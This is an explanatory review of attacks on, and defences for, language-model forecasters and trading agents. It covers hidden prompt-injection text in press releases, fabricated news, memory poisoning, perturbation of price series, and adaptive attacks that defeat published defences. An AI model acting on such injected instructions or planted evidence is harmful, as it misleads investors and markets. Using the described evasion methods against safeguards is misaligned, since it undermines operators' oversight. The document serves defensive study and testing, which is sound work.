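# Defending large language models against adversarial manipulation in forecasting, cross-modal inference and reasoning

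## What a language model reads when it forecasts or reasons, and who can tamper with it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of text and calculates which fragment of text, or token, is likely to come next. Repeating that step produces sentences, and one such network can summarise a company report, describe a chart, put a probability on an event or set out the reasons for a decision. Finance firms took the technology up early. Bagattini, Brière and colleagues, in *Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance*, polled experts at a workshop in June 2024, and about 85% of the 32 who answered said that their organisation already used language models, mostly for work on large amounts of text. Language models now also place orders. By September 2026 the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts on which software agents can trade, a figure that Wang and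 Saxena (2026) cite in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*

These uses are all vulnerable because the model's answer depends on what it reads, and much of that comes from strangers. Someone who wants a particular forecast may be able to get it with a false figure or an invented news story, without breaking into the forecaster's computers. Such material is called *adversarial input*, meaning data that someone has altered or invented to make the model give a wrong answer or one that person has chosen.

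### One question on its way through a system

Suppose an investor asks a trading assistant about Pellow Foods, an imaginary biscuit maker: will this share rise this week?

The model reads the question along with standing instructions from the assistant's operator, which set the model's task and the form of its answer. The assistant usually adds what it has on file about the investor. The agent that Wang and Saxena (2026) tested in *Fake News, Real Crashes* receives the current holding, the money available and a setting for how aggressively to trade. An advice service might add age, income or family circumstances.

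The system next fetches past prices and trading volumes from a data supplier and calculates indicators such as moving averages. It may write these into the prompt as text. Alternatively, it may first pass them to a *time-series language model*, a large pretrained model that predicts the next numbers in a sequence, and put that prediction into the prompt.

A *retrieval-augmented forecaster* searches for news, gives what it finds to a language model and asks for a forecast. Lu and Zhang (2026) describe a typical sequence in *The Corroboration Illusion*. The model writes search queries, and a search engine returns the closest-matching articles from before the forecast date. The model then scores each article for relevance, keeps the best and summarises them. Finally, it makes several forecasts, and the system reports the median. Larger systems search far more widely. Zhang and Stadie (2026)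 rebuilt the AIA Forecaster, a system in commercial use, from its published description in *One Fabrication Is Enough*. Ten agents each run up to six searches and read five passages per search, for a total of up to 300 passages per question. A supervising model then runs its own searches.

The chart might come from the company's latest presentation or from a screenshot the investor uploaded. A vision component turns the picture into the same kind of internal representation as the words. If the news coverage describes record biscuit sales but the chart shows sales falling since March, the answer depends on how the model combines the two. Drawing a conclusion from different kinds of input together is called *cross-modal inference*.

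The model's own intermediate conclusions also become input. If the system wrote at an early step, or saved in its memory last Tuesday, that Pellow's margins are improving, later steps use that note as a premise.

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena write the process for a trading agent as a function. On day d,

π(m_d, x_d) = (α_d, q_d, tp_d, sl_d)

Here m is the market snapshot and x is the text: news, social media, company fundamentals and analysts' comments. On the right, α is the decision to buy, sell or hold, q is the number of shares, and tp and sl are the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. An attacker who cannot change π, the agent itself, may still be able to change m or x.

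### Who can write to each input

STEWARD, the trading system in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026), reads nine news feeds, company filings with the US securities regulator, nine series of economic statistics, and daily price and valuation data on 80 shares and 21 funds. All of this is public web data, but an outsider would find it very hard to alter an official statistic and much easier to get a story into a news feed.

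| Input | Who can write to it | What they might want | What a defender controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers (prices, volumes, accounts) | Traders, whose orders make the price; the company, in its own accounts; a data supplier, or an intruder in its systems | A forecast that tips from "fall" to "rise"; a better credit or risk rating | Choice of suppliers; comparison with a second source; checks for implausible or inconsistent figures |
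| News text | Anyone who can post, run a website or pay for a press release | A trade in a chosen direction, often after taking a position that profits from it | Which outlets the search covers; what proof of origin an item needs; how many independent reports a decision needs |
| Images (charts, scanned documents) | The author of the report or web page; the user who uploads a file | A misread trend; an instruction that software picks up and people overlook | Whether the system asks for the figures behind a chart; comparison of image, text and numbers |
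| Reasoning premises | The user; another agent or an earlier step; the author of anything now in the system's memory | A conclusion that follows correctly from a false start | Which statements need checking before use; who may write to memory; a record of each step |
| Personal attributes | The applicant; an adviser who fills in the form; an identity thief | A loan or an account; worse treatment for somebody else | Which attributes reach the model; identity checks; comparison of answers when one attribute changes |

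A person who trades heavily in a thinly traded share changes its price. The data supplier then reports the manipulated price correctly, so a check on the supplier will not catch the attack. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks that alter reported figures in company accounts while keeping the accounts consistent, so a test of whether the columns add up would not catch them either.

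News is the input most open to tampering. Zhang and Stadie point out that the search services behind deployed forecasters index paid press-release wires, syndicated feeds and low-reputation outlets alongside major publishers. Lu and Zhang add that news crawlers collect from tens of thousands of web domains without vetting them. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical seller who hides adversarial material in the images on a product page to make a shopping assistant more likely to recommend the product. Tampering with memory takes longer to notice. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena warn that a false entry can bias trade after trade, and that the losses look like ordinary market noise.

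A brokerage cannot stop strangers from publishing, but it has more control over what its system does with the material it reads. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) assumes that some adversarial input will get through, and therefore proposes dividing the system into four parts. The first retrieves outside material and treats all of it as untrusted. The second estimates signals and target positions but cannot change the limits on them. The third checks the price, size and other properties of each order against fixed rules, and the fourth keeps independent records.

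### Small changes, and what an attacker knows

Research on the subject began with genuine items that someone had altered slightly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard illustration. A network correctly labels a photograph "panda" but gives a different label to a second photograph, although a person sees two identical pictures. In symbols, if f is the model and x the genuine input, the attacker looks for an altered input x̃ such that

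‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ε and f(x̃) ≠ f(x),

where ε is a small limit on the size of the change. For Pellow Foods, x could be thirty closing prices, and x̃ the same thirty with a few of them off by a tenth of a percent.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards institute NIST, traces such attacks back to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. The name "adversarial examples" dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also reported that an image altered to fool one network often fools others trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, through which many tiny changes can add up to a large effect.

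A defence that guarantees a stable answer for every change below ε offers no protection against an invented news article, because the article is not a small change to an existing input.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A *white-box attacker* knows the model's parameters and can calculate which small change will have the most effect. A *black-box attacker* can at most send inputs and see outputs. Vassilev and colleagues place *grey-box attackers*, who might know the model's design but not its parameters, between the two. They concede that the white-box assumption is strong but defend it as a test of the worst case.

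An attacker could plausibly have the parameters of the model behind some trading systems. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency market with 3,505 user-funded accounts, all running on Qwen3-235B, whose parameters anyone can download. An attacker there could have downloaded the model but might not have known the users' instructions. When the parameters are secret, a black-box attacker can build a substitute from the target's answers and hope that an attack on the substitute also works on the target, as Shayegani and colleagues explain. Someone who plants false news can manage with even less access. Zhang and Stadie assume an attacker who knows only the forecasting question, publishes an article and never sees the model's output.

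### False instructions and false evidence

Suppose someone wants the assistant to recommend Pellow Foods. They could publish a press release about a new ginger biscuit and add a line, in white type on a white background, telling any software that reads the page to rate the share a "buy". This is *prompt injection*, which means placing text in the model's input that tries to give it new instructions. They could instead publish a press release with nothing hidden in it, falsely announcing that a supermarket chain has ordered the biscuit for all its shops. This is *information injection*, which means placing false evidence, containing no instructions, where the model will read and use it.

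Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model reads instructions and data as a single stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an old attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately, but a language model predicts the next token from all the earlier text, including both the operator's instructions and a stranger's press release. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete cure, and advises operators to limit what a deceived system can do. Defenders can still look for commands to software in texts that shouldn't contain them, such as press releases, and developers can train models to give such commands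 less weight.

The false announcement of a supermarket order contains no command. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena describe a trading agent's input contract as "treat news as evidence and act on it", which plausible fake news satisfies. An agent that buys Pellow shares after reading the announcement has followed every rule its operator wrote. An agent that refused to act on such announcements would be useless when a supermarket placed a real order. In their tests, false information changed the agent's trade roughly four times as often as injected instructions did.

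They also argue that a report's wording does not determine whether the event it describes happened. A true report and a false report of the same event can share vocabulary, structure and tone. If a filter labels each item fabricated or genuine by examining only its wording, then to the extent that it cannot distinguish the two, any adjustment that catches more false reports must also reject more genuine ones.

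The argument does not cover clumsy fabrications, which a filter can catch by their style. It also applies only to filters that judge a single item by its wording. A defender can ask for *provenance*, meaning verifiable information about where an item came from and who published it, or look for the same report from an unconnected source. Both checks take time, and in trading, news loses value quickly.

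People fall for false evidence too. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House, and within three minutes the S&P 500 had lost an estimated $136 billion in value. A human trader who sees such a message may hesitate or check a second source, but an autonomous agent will do so only if its operator has designed it to.

### One model for many tasks and many users

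A bank that uses separate programs for fraud scores, news sentiment and price forecasts has some accidental protection, because a trick that fools the sentiment program may well not affect the other two. When one language model does all three jobs, a style of writing that makes it overrate Pellow's prospects can affect the summary, the risk note and the forecast together, so none of them is an independent check on the others. The bank may also be unable to fix the model. In the poll by Bagattini and colleagues, 41% of respondents used an outside supplier's closed model without modifying it.

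Agents serving customers of different firms share weaknesses because they run on a handful of models and read the same public feeds. One false post can therefore reach thousands of agents without extra effort from its author and push their orders in the same direction at once.

The evidence that adding a second model from another supplier would help is discouraging. Lu and Zhang found that articles written by one model also shifted the forecasts of a model from a different family. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, the same false items changed the decisions of four models from three suppliers. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a study in which ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

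Different kinds of attack probably transfer between models for different reasons. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that small alterations to an image transfer because networks with the same task draw similar boundaries between categories. False news transfers because the conclusion would follow if the news were true. Using a greater variety of models might therefore help against altered images, but a defender needs a greater variety of evidence against false news.

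Agents that share a model and a feed may not always fail together, because they still hold different positions and follow different instructions. Wang and Saxena found that the success of false information varied widely from stock to stock and depended on whether the agent had been about to buy or to hold. Sharing a model also means that its supplier can repair it for every customer. Operators should still expect failures to tend to coincide, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes.

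### Attack, error and unfair treatment

The forecast for Pellow Foods can also be wrong when nobody has interfered. Lu and Zhang ran one of their forecasters twice on the same questions, changing only the random seed, and measured 12% "spurious flips", in which a forecast crossed the 50% line by chance. Their forecasters, which use small models, were also badly wrong when genuine news coverage suggested the wrong outcome. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such errors from the study of adversarial machine learning. The distinction matters in practice because an attacker can study a defence and try again.

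Unfair treatment can also occur without an attacker. Bagattini and colleagues warn that language models used in finance could refuse loans to marginalised groups because of biases in the training data. For example, two applicants with identical finances might receive different answers because one mentioned her age.

The same operator has to deal with all three. A customer who has lost money or been refused a loan sees only a bad answer, and the operator must work out from one set of records whether an attacker, chance or a bias in the model caused it. The causes can also combine. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena note that an attacker can deliberately create the market shock that a fragile agent handles badly.

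Fixing one problem can also worsen another. Vassilev and colleagues report that robustness to attack trades off against both accuracy and fairness. Lu and Zhang found that a more cautious prompt and a stricter relevance filter improved their forecasters' predictions when there was no attack. But these changes also made the forecasters easier to manipulate, because the filter discarded genuine articles faster than fabricated ones.

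## How to measure an attack and test a defence

The cautious prompt and the stricter filter that Lu and Zhang tried both made the forecasters easier to manipulate, yet both would have passed a test that used only genuine news. Testing a defence therefore requires a series of runs on the same questions, in which the tester changes one thing at a time.

### Before the attack

The tester first writes down what the attacker knows, what they can change, how many attempts they get and what counts as success. The attacker in Zhang and Stadie's tests never sees an answer, whereas the attacker in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds. If that agent's defence raises alarms, the attack must succeed before the first alarm. Zhang and Stadie fixed their questions, articles and measures before the runs that used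 them, so they could not pick the most striking ones afterwards.

The tester next does a *clean run*, in which the system answers the question with nothing altered or added, and repeats it to find out how much the answers vary by chance. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena reran their trading agent 150 times without an attack, and it never changed its action or the number of shares. With Zhang and Stadie's forecasters, 16.7% of the forecasts that opposed the attacker's chosen direction switched to it in a second clean run, probably because many of them predicted price moves close to zero. A reversal rate of 20% under attack would therefore be a clear effect in the trading agent but barely distinguishable from chance in these forecasters.

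The tester also needs a harmless control, because any new article, even a true one, may change a forecast. The control is a genuine article placed where the false one will go. On Zhang and Stadie's stock questions, a genuine article changed 22% of decisions (up, down or no call) and a fabricated one changed 64%. About a third of the fabricated article's effect therefore came from adding a new document, and the rest from the invented claim.

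### Measuring the effect

The attack itself can run in two ways. The tester can place the false article directly in front of the model, which measures how strongly the model reacts to it. Or the tester can add the article to the archive and let the system search as usual, which also measures whether the system finds it. *Exposure* is the share of runs in which the attacker's material reached the model:

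exposure = runs in which the material reached the model / all runs

Two systems can look equally vulnerable for different reasons. When Zhang and Stadie let the systems search for themselves, a simple forecaster and their rebuilt AIA Forecaster both reversed 33% of opposing forecasts. The AIA Forecaster found the false article in 88% of runs, but the simple forecaster found it in only 17%, so most of the simple forecaster's reversals happened by chance. Better protection against false articles would therefore help the AIA Forecaster a good deal but do little for the simple one.

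The *attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the attack achieves its goal, and each study defines that goal for itself. Wang and Saxena count any change in the action or the number of shares. For R attacked runs on one share,

attack success rate = (1/R) Σ 1[Dᵣ ≠ D₀]

where D₀ is the clean decision, Dᵣ is the decision in attacked run r, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. By this definition an attack that was meant to make the agent sell also succeeds if the agent buys.

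The *reversal rate* takes direction into account. Let a be +1 if the attacker wants the forecast to rise and −1 if the attacker wants it to fall, and let y₀ and y₁ be the clean and attacked forecasts. Then

reversal rate = Pr[sign(y₁) = a, given that sign(y₀) = −a]

The measure leaves out forecasts that already agreed with the attacker, since there was nothing to reverse. For yes-or-no questions, it uses whether the forecast is above or below 50% instead of the sign.

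A forecast can also move a long way without crossing the line. Lu and Zhang measure the *shift in probability* towards the attacker's side and subtract the shift that control articles cause:

Δp = s × (p_attack − p_clean)

net Δp = Δp(attack) − Δp(control)

Here s is +1 if the attacker wants "yes" and −1 if the attacker wants "no". Subtracting the effect of balanced articles can change the conclusion. In one forecaster, five false articles arguing for "yes" moved the probability by 0.215 in the attacker's favour, and five arguing for "no" moved it by only 0.097. But balanced articles on the same topics raised the forecasts by 0.036 on their own, which increased the first shift and reduced the second. The net shifts are therefore 0.215 − 0.036 = 0.179 and 0.097 + 0.036 = 0.133, much closer together.

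### Counting attempts and successes

Success rates from different studies are often not comparable, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They examine a published comparison in which one method of attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first figure counted a success if one of 392 responses, picked by a scoring model, was judged harmful, and the second allowed a single response. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

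1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

so an attack that works once in a hundred tries will work at least once in 392 tries with a probability of 98%.

The formula can overestimate the success of repeated attempts when p is an average over many cases. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks: 4.7% success at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. If every case had the same 4.7% chance, the formula would give 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred. The real figures are lower because some cases are much harder than others. To measure what a persistent attacker can do, a tester should therefore run the repeated attempts rather than extrapolate from one.

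Errors in judging success matter as well. Many studies ask a second language model whether an attack worked. Suppose that this judge recognises a share t of true successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

t × α + f × (1 − α)

If a judge correctly flags 90% of successful attacks (t = 0.9) and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones (f = 0.3), a true success rate of 50% is measured as 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can be right 80% of the time on two equally vulnerable systems and still score one at 60% and the other at 46%. Forecasting tests mostly avoid this problem because an ordinary program can compare two probabilities or two orders.

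### How average accuracy can hide harm

The *Brier score* is the usual measure of a probability forecast. If p is the forecast and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not,

Brier score = (p − y)², averaged over all questions

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. An attack can improve the score, as when Lu and Zhang pushed a forecaster towards "no" and its score went from 0.250 to 0.217. Only about 15% of their questions had the answer "yes", so an attacker who argued for "no" was usually right.

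Zhang and Stadie give a clearer example. They attacked forecasts on 183 stock questions, each with one fabricated article arguing for a rise or a fall, and later checked whether the forecasts got the direction right. By chance, the articles argued for the wrong direction on 87 questions and the right one on 96.

| Questions | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Article's direction wrong (87) | 50.4% | 14.9% |
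| Article's direction right (96) | 45.6% | 86.0% |
| All (183) | 47.9% | 52.2% |

The bottom row is the weighted average of the two above it:

(87 × 50.4 + 96 × 45.6) / 183 = 47.9

(87 × 14.9 + 96 × 86.0) / 183 = 52.2

The attacked forecaster had largely stopped making forecasts of its own, but the average alone does not show this. It rose slightly, by an amount within the range of chance. The attacker's direction was right on 96 of 183 questions (52.5%), and the attacked forecaster's accuracy was almost the same. Had the attacker been right only a third of the time, the same two rates would have given an average of about 39%.

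The pattern recurred on questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. Average accuracy rose from 54.8% to 56.3% overall, but fell from 51.2% to 26.7% on questions where the article was wrong. Zhang and Stadie therefore define *harm* as the fall in accuracy on questions where the attacker's direction is wrong. Only someone who knows which articles are false can calculate it, so it is a measure for tests with planted articles. A brokerage that monitors its assistant's live accuracy may not notice an attack.

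### Testing the defence

The tester now switches the defence on and repeats both the clean and the attacked runs. The tester should compare the defended system under attack with the same defended system without an attack. Otherwise, a defence that only makes an agent trade less could appear to block attacks.

Wang and Saxena checked for this mistake in their own work. They had scored three teams of trading agents against the clean decisions of a single agent. When they rescored each team against its own clean decisions, the attack success rate rose from 74.5% to 83.5% for agents that debated, but only from 9.0% to 9.5% for a hierarchical team, in which several analysts report to one trader. That makes it less likely that the hierarchical team did well just by staying passive. The check is weak, however, because the agents decided to trade only one of the eight shares when there was no attack.

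Defences also cost something on ordinary days. *Clean decisions changed* is the share of questions on which switching on the defence alters the decision although nobody is attacking:

clean decisions changed = questions on which D_defended ≠ D_undefended / all questions

When Zhang and Stadie had a model remove passages it considered fabricated, 27% of decisions changed. But a second run of the undefended system changed 18% of decisions by chance, so the filter accounts for only about 9 percentage points. This estimate is rough because chance and the filter can alter the same decision, but without the second run the filter would have looked about three times as disruptive as it was.

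In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also measure how many of the user's tasks an agent completes, with and without an attack. This measure matters because an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

A defence that sorts genuine items from altered ones can make two kinds of error:

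false rejection rate = genuine items flagged / all genuine items

false acceptance rate = altered items let through / all altered items

Zhang and Stadie showed 975 passages one at a time to four models and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 97.9% of the fabricated passages (a false acceptance rate of 2.1%) and 45.7% of the genuine ones (the false rejection rate). Because most news is genuine, a false rejection rate this high would make most flags wrong. If 100 passages in 10,000 were fabricated, the models would flag about 98 of them along with some 4,500 genuine passages, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would be fabricated.

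Small hints can also make a detector look better than it is. When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, a hint no forecaster in use gets, the models picked the fabricated one in 94% of cases.

Many detectors give each item a score and flag everything beyond a threshold. Moving the threshold to accept fewer false items also rejects more genuine ones, so a low false acceptance rate means little without the false rejection rate. Lu and Zhang set one detector's threshold to reject 5% of genuine articles, then counted how many false ones it caught. Wang and Saxena likewise recommend reporting attack success at a fixed false rejection rate.

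### Marked and unmarked false items

How a tester presents a false item can decide the result. In most of their experiments, Wang and Saxena added the item at the end of the news, under a marker labelling it adversarial. They later repeated part of the test with the item as an ordinary headline at the top of the news. Each of four models made 108 decisions in each condition.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its decision in 0% of trials when the items carried the marker and in 46% when they were mixed into the feed. Anyone who saw only the first result would have called the model immune. The attack's success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 34% to 60%, while against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it rose from 67% to 72% and against GPT-4.1-mini it stayed at 70%.

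The experiment cannot show that the marker alone made the difference, because the item's position changed too. Wang and Saxena acknowledge this and attribute the effect to the presentation as a whole. Testing marked and unmarked items in both positions would separate the two causes. A brokerage choosing a model doesn't need to wait for that experiment, though, since no attacker will label false news as false. The percentages apply to the twelve items that had worked best on the researchers' main agent.

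### Why a defence must face an adaptive attacker

The tests so far use attacks prepared in advance. An *adaptive attacker* knows which defence is in use and designs an attack to get past it, usually by trying one, looking at the result and revising the attack.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers out of a model. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. For each defence, the team chose the attack it expected to work best from four families. The first uses the model's internal parameters to calculate changes to the prompt, the second trains an attacking model by trial and error, and the third has a language model propose variants and keeps the most successful. The fourth was a public competition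 with more than 500 participants.

The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against Spotlighting, which marks parts of the text to help the model keep to the user's task, fixed attacks succeeded about 1% of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to ignore instructions inside data, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Attacks on a detector called MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

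These figures are not a ranking of the defences, because the team tested them on different tasks. The team also deliberately gave its attackers ample computing power, so the results show that attackers can break these defences but not how much computing power they need.

A later study by He and colleagues retested seven of the 12 defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. With a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks therefore did better, as Nasr and colleagues had found, but by much less. Even this difference may be overstated, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability. He and colleagues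 also report that their own new defence kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, but this figure comes from the defence's designers, as did the near-zero rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned.

A failed attack may only mean that the attack was poor. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares two automated methods on 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a method that only reads the model's answers succeeded in 45.2% of cases, while one that uses the model's parameters, and so has more information, succeeded in 24.1%. Attacks built on small models did not transfer to GPT-5, so testing GPT-5 with them would reveal almost nothing about its resistance to an attack made for it.

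A model's measured robustness also depends on the attacker's ability. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) reported that fewer than 1% of the attacks collected from people in a public competition succeeded against recent Gemini models. The researchers then set teams of AI agents to attack in 100 new scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon resisted three weaker attacking models in every scenario when each had 150 queries. When the attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon, the target model resisted in 87% of scenarios at 150 queries and in 66% at the maximum of 320. The researchers switched off Gemini's external protections for these tests, and the attacker's goals were mostly harmless actions, which a model may be less likely to refuse than a theft. Even so, a claim of robustness is hard to interpret unless it names the attacking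 model and the number of queries.

Some defences have held up. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against fixed rules outside the model. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed against Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They used one small model and one handwritten attack, and present the result as a single data point. A larger test, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine set-ups meant to keep secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked the outgoing answers, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks.

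Such checks work when the operator can state in advance what must never happen, such as releasing a password or paying an unknown account. Buying Pellow shares because of the invented supermarket order does not break a rule of this kind.

Most research on adaptive attackers concerns injected instructions, and tests of false evidence have been less demanding. Wang and Saxena wrote their false items once, without consulting the agent, and Zhang and Stadie did not refine their articles against the filter. Their attackers also receive no feedback from the forecaster, which rules out trial and error on the live system. But an attacker could rebuild a forecaster from its published description, as Zhang and Stadie did, and practise on the copy. A demanding test of a news-reading system would give the attacker such a copy with the defence installed, allow a stated number of practice attempts, and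 count how many articles the attacker then has to publish.

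## Detecting and repairing altered numerical data

Altering Pellow Foods' price history is harder than publishing a false story about the company, but people notice a strange story much sooner than a few hundred slightly wrong prices. Defences for numerical data therefore rely on software that looks for signs of tampering. Most of these defences come from research on electricity, where outsiders may be able to access the meters and sensors that supply the readings.

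### How forecasters read numbers

*Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMTime, one of four forecasters that recur in this research. LLMTime writes a series as a string of digits and has an ordinary language model continue the string. The model needs no training on the series, but the way it splits digits into tokens affects its forecasts. This is partly why GPT-4 sometimes forecast worse than the older GPT-3.

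Time-LLM also uses an ordinary language model without changing it. A small trained module converts the series into a form the language model can process and converts the result back into numbers. A text prefix describes the task.

TimeGPT and TimesFM were trained on numerical series instead of text. TimeGPT is a commercial product from Nixtla, and customers can send it data but cannot inspect its parameters. Google trained TimesFM on 100 billion data points and published the parameters, so an attacker can study it as a white box. TimesFM cuts a series into short segments called patches (*Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, 2026) and processes them in order, much as a language model processes tokens.

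These models also change quickly. According to *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025), TimesFM 2.0 accepts a longer history than 1.0, and 2.5 adds forecasts of a range of likely values while using fewer parameters. The results of a security test on one version may therefore not apply to the next.

### How small changes distort a forecast

Small changes to past values have a large effect if they all push the forecast the same way. Take the simplest possible forecaster, a weighted sum of n past values:

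ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If an attacker may change each value by at most ε, the best choice is to raise the values with positive weights and lower those with negative weights. Random errors of the same size partly cancel out:

coordinated change in ŷ = ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

typical random change in ŷ = ε × √(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

When all the weights are the same size, the coordinated change is √n times larger, or about ten times larger for 96 past values. The ratio differs in practice because neural networks are not simple sums.

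In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) developed an attack that does not require the model's weights, only the ability to submit series and read the forecasts. The attack adds a small random signal to the history and tests whether the forecast moves towards a chosen target. It uses the result to estimate which way to push each past value, then moves them all by a small fixed amount. The target was random noise, so the attack aimed to make forecasts useless, not to make a price appear to rise.

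The researchers gave each forecaster 96 past values, asked for the next 48 and set the size of the changes at 2% of the dataset's mean. They used Istanbul traffic counts, weather measurements, daily exchange rates for eight currencies and two sets of readings from electricity transformers. For comparison, they also tested random noise of the same strength. The table gives the average absolute error for some of the combinations.

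| Forecaster and data | Unaltered | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-4, traffic | 0.779 | 0.864 | 1.214 |
| LLMTime with GPT-4, exchange rates | 0.152 | 0.182 | 0.199 |
| TimeGPT, exchange rates | 0.368 | 0.413 | 0.556 |
| TimeGPT, transformers (first set) | 0.192 | 0.193 | 0.198 |
| TimesNet, exchange rates | 0.184 | 0.195 | 0.194 |

On exchange rates, the attack increased TimeGPT's error by 51%, compared with 12% for random noise. On the first transformer dataset, it increased the error by only 3%. The attack increased the error of TimesNet, a conventional neural network trained on each dataset, no more than noise did on exchange rates. Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on language models are generally less robust than conventional ones. That fits most of their results, but the differences between datasets are as large as those between models.

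A 2% error is also large for a closing price. A brokerage would find it by comparing its feed with a second supplier's, even if it knew nothing about adversarial attacks.

An attacker can also choose which direction a forecast moves. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six pretrained forecasters and made their forecasts flip, drift or change scale. Changing the whole trend was easier than changing one part of the forecast. Attacks that used TimesFM's parameters increased its error almost fifty-fold on one dataset. The attacks were not always subtle, because the researchers let each value change by between a quarter of the input's variance and all of it. None of the eight datasets contained prices.

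They found that the most recent values had the most influence, so a defender should verify those most strictly. Giving a forecaster a longer history improved its ordinary accuracy but also gave the attacker more to alter. When the history grew from 128 values to 512 and the attacker could change half of them, the forecasting error rose more than sevenfold.

Many published attacks would be hard to carry out on a live feed. A system that forecasts every day from the last 100 prices uses Tuesday's price in 100 forecasts. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that earlier attacks alter each window separately, so the same Tuesday can have a different false price in each one. An operator who stores every price on arrival and compares later copies with it would catch these discrepancies with little effort. The attacker would then have to choose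 one false price per day and use it in every window.

However, checking only the share being forecast is not enough. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) showed that when a model forecasts several series together, an attacker can mislead it about one by altering a few of the others. The paper suggests that someone could do this in the stock market by trading the other shares. Pellow's reported prices would then be correct everywhere, and so would those of the shares the attacker had traded.

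### Noise that nobody intended

Ordinary data faults can make some forecasters less accurate even without an attacker. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters*, added faults such as random noise and missing values to a collection of real series. The average error of LLMTime with GPT-4 rose from 0.696 to 0.733 with random noise and to 0.912 with missing values. With a small Llama 3 model, random noise raised the error from 0.721 to 1.031. The error of a simple linear model, fitted only to the same input sequence, stayed at about 0.71 throughout.

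Liu and colleagues recommend filters that smooth the input as a practical defence, but Park and colleagues found that they helped only a little. On exchange rates, two filters slightly raised GPT-4o's error, from 0.360 to 0.372 with one and 0.362 with the other, while the linear model's error was 0.230 with no filter. To save money, that comparison used only the last test window of each series, so the exact figures mean little.

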